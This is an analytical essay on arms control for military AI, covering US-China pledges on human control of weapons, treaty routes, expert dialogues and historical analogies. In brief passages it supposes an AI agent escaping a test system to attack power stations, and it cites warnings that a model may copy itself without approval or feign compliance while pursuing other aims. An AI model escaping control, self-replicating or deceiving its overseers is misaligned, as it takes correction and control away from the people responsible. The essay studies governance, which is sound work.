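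The clearest agreement so far between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a single sentence that defined no terms and included no means of checking compliance. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022.

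The framework would have predicted that rivals would agree here first, since they give up little by making the promise and would gain little by breaking it. The statement may also have changed little, because neither country was known to be planning to automate a launch. Its main value may be that it gives later negotiators wording to build on. They could ask, for example, whether "control" requires a person to see the raw sensor data as well as the software's conclusion.

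Talks on AI in general have been less regular. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. Their two texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government used "AI". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

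Neither passage mentions weapons, but the channel could still help in a military crisis if the right people answer it. If an American AI agent got out of a company's test system and started attacking Chinese power stations, a quick call could persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not the start of a war. The two armed forces already have hotlines, but Chinese officers have sometimes failed to answer them in a crisis, so the value of a new line would depend on the instructions given to the people at each end.

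By one account, Trump and Xi went further at Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, and describes it as covering "major" decisions, which is a much smaller promise than "always".

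Unless "involved" is defined, it is hard to say what the United States or China would have to stop doing. The word could mean that an officer examines each target for an hour, that an officer spends five seconds on each, or that a crew launches a swarm and then leaves it unattended. Under the last reading, both the Pentagon and the Chinese military could keep every programme they have.

A vague understanding can still be useful. The tacit restraint on testing anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War had no agreed text, but each side could observe whether the other was testing them. Outsiders can't see whether a Chinese officer is examining a list of targets or just approving it. If governments can't check a promise, they at least need to know what it means, and in this case they don't.

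The next step is uncertain partly because some Americans want to wait. *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, an opinion column by Mahmood (2026), reports that US policymakers want to extend the country's lead over China in AI to as much as two years before they negotiate. Mahmood objects that past agreements on strategic weapons came either between equals or after the weaker side decided that it could not win. In the naval treaty of 1922, an example of the second kind, Japan accepted three large warships for every five that Britain and the United States each had, because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, once its leaders were no longer willing to accept a smaller fleet.

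That example partly supports the American hawks, since a strong lead did bring about a deal. However, the deal lasted only as long as the weaker party felt weak. It also could work without inspectors, because battleships are very hard to hide. But a country that accepted a lower limit on AI because it was behind could catch up in secret.

### A treaty without the great powers

Since a single state can block agreement in the CCW, the 98 states could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions. These are bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets don't explode when they land and later kill people who find them, often children.

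Talks on cluster munitions in the CCW had stalled by 2007, so Norway and a group of like-minded states started their own. Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the CCW: states committed themselves to the goal before they joined, they had a two-year deadline, they could decide by vote, and campaign groups took part alongside governments. The convention was ready in 2008. Wan and colleagues count 111 states in it, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

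The General Assembly is another route. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, so its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if the experts produce a good draft by 2028 and one or two states then block it.

Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, almost 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million bomblets. The treaty has also had some influence on countries that have not joined. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, citing the political environment as well as falling orders. Wan and colleagues argue that using these weapons now damages a state's reputation in a way it did not before.

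That deterrent has not been strong enough to prevent the use of cluster munitions in a major war. Russia and Ukraine have both used them, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023, when ordinary shells were running short. In 2025 Lithuania left the convention banning them, and several other neighbours of Russia, including Finland and Poland, began to leave the similar treaty on landmines. The withdrawals came once an invasion seemed possible, from countries that had joined when it seemed unlikely. This fits Lamberth and Scharre's view that a weapon's military value usually outweighs its horror.

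Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise. An investigator who finds unexploded bomblets in a field knows that someone used cluster munitions there. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered, so an investigator could tell them apart only if the drone's memory survived. If campaigners accused a government of using autonomous weapons, it could say that a person had been in control. A treaty that required its members to keep attack records would at least let them prove their innocence, and a state that refused to show its records would look more suspicious than it does now.

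The members might matter more this time. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries, and they were among the 50 states that called for a mandate in October. If they joined a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, their companies could no longer sell such weapons, and their armies would have to ask how their American allies were using drones in joint operations. NATO countries have had to settle similar questions about cluster munitions. So far, however, these three governments have asked only for negotiations that include the great powers, and they may be much less keen on a treaty that would bind them but not Russia.

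Such a treaty would do little directly to slow the rivalry between the United States and China, because neither country arms in response to what Ireland or Mexico has. It could help indirectly by producing a precise definition and a working method of checking compliance, which the great powers could adopt later if they ever wanted a limit of their own. It could also keep some of the cheapest autonomous weapons off the market, which would matter a great deal to the countries where civil wars are most likely.

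Supporters have to decide whether to begin now or wait for the CCW experts to finish in 2028. Waiting keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but armies may come to depend on the weapons in the meantime. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a weapon is sometimes easier to ban before armed forces rely on it. By late 2026 a few autonomous weapons had reportedly attacked targets on their own, but no army had deployed them widely, which may change after two more years of war and testing.

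## Is an expert community for military AI missing, and would it matter?

The government experts who are to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 can draw on at least six groups of specialists who have worked on military AI or on the dangers of AI in general. One of these groups has brought Americans and Chinese together since 2019. So people who blame weak restraint on a missing epistemic community must mean that the present groups lack something the Cold War physicists had.

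### Five groups and their limits

A few academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 to get governments to discuss military robots. Governments began doing so at the UN in 2014, and ICRAC has since celebrated achieving its original mission. Its 38 members include roboticists, lawyers and philosophers, as well as Altmann and Sauer, who proposed the "glass box", but it lists nobody at a Chinese or Russian institution. ICRAC also co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, as it reminded UN delegates in 2025, and that role gives an official in Washington or Moscow an easy reason to discount its advice.

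The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was closer to Haas's idea of an epistemic community. Germany's foreign ministry funded it from 2017, and a Berlin institute ran it with the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, a large Pentagon contractor. Engineers, lawyers and military analysts from a wide range of countries met in Berlin for two and a half days at a time, and nobody was allowed to reveal who had said what. In iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), they agreed, for example, that commanders need predictable weapons but that an enemy can exploit predictability. They were still making recommendations to the CCW's government experts in iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021). But the CCW talks in Geneva were their main route to governments, and any great power could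 ignore them there.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have more scientific prestige. They bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI, including that it should not copy itself without human approval or help someone design weapons of mass destruction. They are mainly concerned about people losing control of AI, and have said much less about drones and targeting software.

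The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched at the first military AI summit in 2023, does cover weapons. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the third summit's text included recommendations from the commission's report. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor China endorsed that text, though China sent a delegation that explained its own concept of "human-centered" military AI.

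The General Assembly set up the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for non-military uses of AI, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts it among efforts to understand civilian AI. The panel would otherwise seem better placed, because its 40 members include American, Chinese and Russian specialists.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The nearest thing to the old physicists' meetings is a track-two dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019, after Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired a security centre at Tsinghua. The teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They meet in third countries, and two private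 foundations have paid for the meetings. Colin Kahl, once the Pentagon's top policy official, has led the American team.

Several members of the dialogue described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Early on, both teams wrote memos on how they thought AI could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said this was meant to weaken one argument for rushing. An American who thinks the Chinese don't understand how AI can fail will expect them to field unsafe weapons, and may want to cut corners to keep up. The memos gave each team evidence that the other knew the risks.

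Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident and nobody could tell which country was which. In later games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each feared most.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists three points the teams had agreed on by April 2024: AI weapons should comply with the laws of war, they should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use. Kahl said the dialogue's members were proud of this. The timing suggests the dialogue influenced the two leaders, but the United States had already made such a pledge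 in 2022, so if the dialogue changed anyone's mind, it was probably in Beijing. No public record shows whether it did.

Agreeing on definitions has been harder. The American and Chinese teams published two parallel glossaries, although Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, praised its "common glossary". They started with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", and compared the definitions their governments already used. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has grown since, most recently by a single term in January 2026. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) points out that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side had begun to define. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) again gave separate perspectives from an American and a Chinese author. Publishing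 disagreements side by side is honest, but negotiators would still have to choose one definition.

Experts also meet through other channels. American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024, while their governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) reports four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. Feng's *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) describes a meeting of about 40 officials, scholars and business people in August 2026, though they discussed relations in general. Russian specialists seem to have no comparable standing dialogue with Americans about military AI.

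### Divided, not absent

The nuclear cases suggested six conditions for expert influence. The table gives the closest that any of today's groups comes to meeting each one.

| Condition | Closest match | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on how the danger arises | American and Chinese memos on how AI fails | A shared view of human control and of how near human-level AI is |
| A specific limit that others can check | Human control of nuclear launches | Any way to check it |
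| Regular meetings, even in bad times | 14 Brookings–Tsinghua rounds in under seven years | Russians |
| Access to leaders in every capital | Former senior officials on both sides | Moscow, and any duty on leaders to respond |
| Freedom to give unwelcome advice | Private funding for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks | Protection for company staff and for scholars at Chinese state universities |
| Leaders who doubt that more weapons bring safety | Trump's and Xi's promises to talk about AI | Any sign that either is slowing down |

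American and Chinese specialists are best described as divided among several groups, and Russian specialists as nearly absent. ICRAC has worked out a detailed case for a treaty but has little influence in Beijing or Washington. The International Dialogues include eminent Chinese scientists but don't concentrate on weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams include former officials and discuss weapons, but they have not produced a verifiable limit. Nobody in military AI today combines the roles of Jerome Wiesner, who in 1961 was an engineer, a believer in arms control and the US president's science adviser.

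"Without access" is accurate for some groups but not for all. A case study in REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, credits the lawyer Robin Geiss, now head of the UN's disarmament research institute, with helping to shape German policy on autonomous weapons. (Universities write these studies to win funding, so they have a reason to exaggerate.) But Germany already wants negotiations, and experts have found it easiest to influence the governments that needed the least persuading.

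The members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are also not pressing very hard for arms control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua advises both countries to deepen the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Those principles are less settled than they sound. According to Yang, Geiss said that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun, however, considers a complete ban unrealistic and thinks AI might bring some benefits there. Geiss and Sun could both sign a statement about human control, but they would disagree about what software it allows.

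### What keeps the specialists apart

**Much of the knowledge is in companies.** Many of the physicists at the early Pugwash conferences had helped build the bomb. R. David Edelman of MIT, a member of the American team, points out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that no state has had a monopoly on AI and that "intergovernmental" meetings generally exclude companies. Diplomats could therefore discuss targeting software without hearing from anyone who has built it.

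**Specialists in AI safety and in arms control seldom work together.** In an article for the Arms Control Association, three nuclear and biological weapons experts describe a "gaping disconnect" between people who fear that AI will escape control or wipe out humanity and those who ask whether a terrorist could use it to make a bomb or a pathogen. Much of the practical work lies between these two concerns, such as studying how software might change the way a government interprets a missile warning.

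**People who worry about military AI disagree about what they are trying to prevent.** Someone who fears superintelligence will want to limit the chips that train large models. Someone who fears that a clash could escalate out of control will want to keep rival drone boats apart, and someone who fears unlawful killing will want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. All three could sign the same open letter, but each would recommend a different treaty to a government.

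The American and Chinese teams also differ on whether human-level AI is coming soon, and the Chinese have tended to be more sceptical. Dong Ting of Tsinghua attributes this partly to a Chinese tradition that sees intelligence as endless learning from experience, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical uses. The second explanation is more convincing, though some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, openly aim for human-level AI.

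**Secrecy and travel rules limit what Chinese and American experts can learn from each other.** An engineer who knows how a Chinese drone picks its targets can't tell an American, wherever they meet. Since 2020 the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the dialogue, says new sanctions make it harder. A young Chinese researcher in military AI would find it very hard to build the American contacts that Velikhov had.

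### Two attempts to fill the gap

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control because many of the unsolved problems are technical. Governments would need to know which parts of a military model inspectors could see, such as its code, training data or activity logs. Fujimoto and Benz also propose testing whether computing power is more closely related to danger in military AI than in AI generally. If it is, researchers could build tamper-resistant devices that measure how much computing each army uses to develop AI. These devices might help with large planning systems but would miss a cheap guidance module on a drone.

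The paper is less persuasive when it suggests that AI models could themselves join international expert communities and help manage conflicting aims. It also warns that a model may pretend to comply while pursuing something else. And a Chinese general who distrusts an American's calculations has even less reason to trust an American AI model.

Fujimoto and Benz's suggestions about institutions are more practical. They cite a proposal for the major AI conferences to help build a scientific consensus on policy, using the UN's climate panel as a model. These conferences already attract large numbers of Chinese researchers, whereas a track-two meeting has room for a few dozen people at most. An open conference can't examine secret weapons, but its members could develop and test verification methods on civilian drones. Fujimoto and Benz also want the two professions to learn each other's vocabulary,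 agree on a set of facts and be open about where they differ. Doing so would come close to producing the shared beliefs and shared tests of evidence that Haas describes.

A second group wants "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint that begins before a technology takes military form. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, brought more than 100 people from universities, governments, weapons laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California. The organisers chose the site because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Afterwards they published seven principles, including meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and a duty on AI developers to help govern the risks. They want a permanent forum and plan a second conference in April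 2027, with the UN's disarmament research institute as a partner.

The 1975 comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Biologists ran the experiments themselves, so they could pause them without military permission. An AI company that pauses may lose customers to a competitor. The organisers acknowledge that many firms don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility, and that a process dominated by Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. Their focus on nuclear and biological dangers also leaves out most autonomous weapons, whose risks it is rather late to anticipate.

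Still, such a forum could take up work that diplomats are dropping. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft final text, and the conference then failed to agree on any text.

HCSS, a Dutch think tank, earlier proposed "trusted communities" of companies and experts from like-minded states. These communities would be easier to organise than a dialogue with China or Russia, but like-minded states are not in an arms race with each other.

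### Scientists who say no

Company scientists might partly substitute for an expert community, because they can refuse to build what an army wants. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left over the project, is now one of ICRAC's officers.

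The protest changed Google's policy for several years but did not stop Maven. Other companies took over the work, and the system later proposed targets in Iran. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it reportedly signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement included wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. But according to a Fudan University analysis of such contracts, the Pentagon's use of several suppliers at once weakens each company's ability to enforce its own rules.

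In early 2026, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Trump administration pushed Anthropic to remove restrictions that kept its model Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, a competitor, quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The dispute made human control of weapons front-page news, but one firm's refusal could not limit what the Pentagon bought from others.

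It also could not limit China. Asked about the American demands in March, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that weapons must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). That was easy to say, and Chinese engineers are much less free to refuse their own army in public. People who want to win the race first can fairly object that staff protests restrain only the more open country. The Cold War physicists avoided this problem because they were persuading both governments.

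The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came closer to their approach. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They shared a policy aim and recognised that one country can't achieve it alone. But the letter was about AI that helps build better AI, not about weapons, and it addressed only one of the governments that would have to agree.

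### Lasers, landmines and germs

Other weapons offer a rough test of whether expert communities matter.

Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross held a series of meetings on blinding lasers with eye doctors, laser specialists, psychologists and military lawyers. The doctors explained that a laser could destroy a soldier's sight from a distance and medicine could do almost nothing to restore it. Chinese or Russian eye doctors could check this as easily as Soviet physicists could check the arithmetic of missile defence. The United States was developing lasers that could blind, and a Chinese company was offering one for export, but both countries accepted the 1995 ban.

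Medical evidence probably helped governments choose a clear line and act early, but the lasers also had little military value. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy, and their own soldiers could be blinded too. The same doctors probably could not have persuaded governments to give up a weapon as useful as artillery.

Landmines were more useful, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty that bans them. Surgeons who treated the victims supplied much of the evidence, and more than a thousand groups campaigned for a ban. When CCW members could agree only on tighter rules in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they agreed on a ban in 1997. In Haas's terms the campaign was mainly a social movement, so states can reach a treaty without an epistemic community. But this treaty does not bind the great powers, whose restraint matters most in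 an arms race.

The history of biological weapons shows that experts with access to leaders can promote weapons as well as restrain them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, argued in Washington that germ weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal and that the United States should not pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer enemies could copy. President Nixon renounced them in 1969. In Moscow, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering had great military promise, and he helped persuade Soviet leaders to expand their secret programme. Both men were distinguished scientists whom leaders trusted, but they did not share a policy aim, which is one of the four things that hold Haas's communities together.

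Experts also could not secure inspections for the ban. In the early 1990s, government specialists examined 21 ways to check compliance and found that some could be useful in combination. The United States rejected the resulting draft agreement in 2001. Fujimoto and Benz blame the failure of verification on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between peaceful and military work. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI.

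### Interests and vetoes

Great-power interests explain much of this pattern. Governments banned blinding lasers, which they hardly needed, and the biggest military powers kept the right to use landmines. The same interests explain the resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) found India, Russia and the United States arguing that existing law was enough, and bdnews24 (2026) reported that Russia and the United States took the same position five years later. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an account of the March 2026 talks from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, describes American delegates again declining to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain operations. The US position had stayed the same even though the presidency had changed parties and specialists had been giving advice throughout.

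Experts have influenced American policy on civilian AI, but even there a change of government undid their work. McNamara credits them with helping to bring about Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set binding safety rules. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

The consensus rule is a weaker explanation, because it doesn't explain why a government would want to block limits. The rule lets a few states block the rest in the CCW, and SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) notes that processes outside the convention are gaining ground. But states adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the same rule. The United States and China could also limit their own weapons without any other state's vote, and they have not done so.

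The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a closer test. By April 2024 its participants, with the same access in both cases, had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and on human oversight of AI weapons in general. Biden and Xi adopted the nuclear principle that November. The broader principle received no comparable endorsement until Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting two years later, and neither government has explained what it would require. The experts agreed about equally on both principles, but the promises required very different military sacrifices. Similarly, the superpowers' 1972 agreement limited missile defences but not missiles with several warheads.

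An expert community could still make a large difference to the odds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that American and Chinese leaders will both want to limit some weapon in the next ten years. If specialists have a workable limit ready in a quarter of such cases, the chance of an agreement is 5%. If they have one ready in three-quarters of them, it rises to 15%. Better preparation would triple the chance, and yet there would most likely be no agreement. (Haas would object that experts can also change what leaders want. If he is right, the gain could be larger.)

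### How to find out

Records of the 2024 nuclear statement would be the best place to start. If Chinese officials were undecided and took the idea from the Tsinghua team, the dialogue had an effect that interests alone can't explain. If Beijing had already decided, the experts mostly gave the two governments a polite way to announce what each already thought. Interviewing the Chinese officials involved could help, though they might have reasons to exaggerate or play down the scholars' influence.

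A harder test of expert influence would be a limit that requires a real military sacrifice. American and Chinese engineers could work with retired naval officers on a rule for keeping armed drone boats apart, try it on unarmed civilian boats, and offer both governments the results. If the governments then adopted a rule they had previously refused, without a frightening incident or a change of leaders, the case for expert influence would be much stronger. If they rejected a rule that plainly worked, the obstacle would be what the governments want, which more meetings would be unlikely to change.
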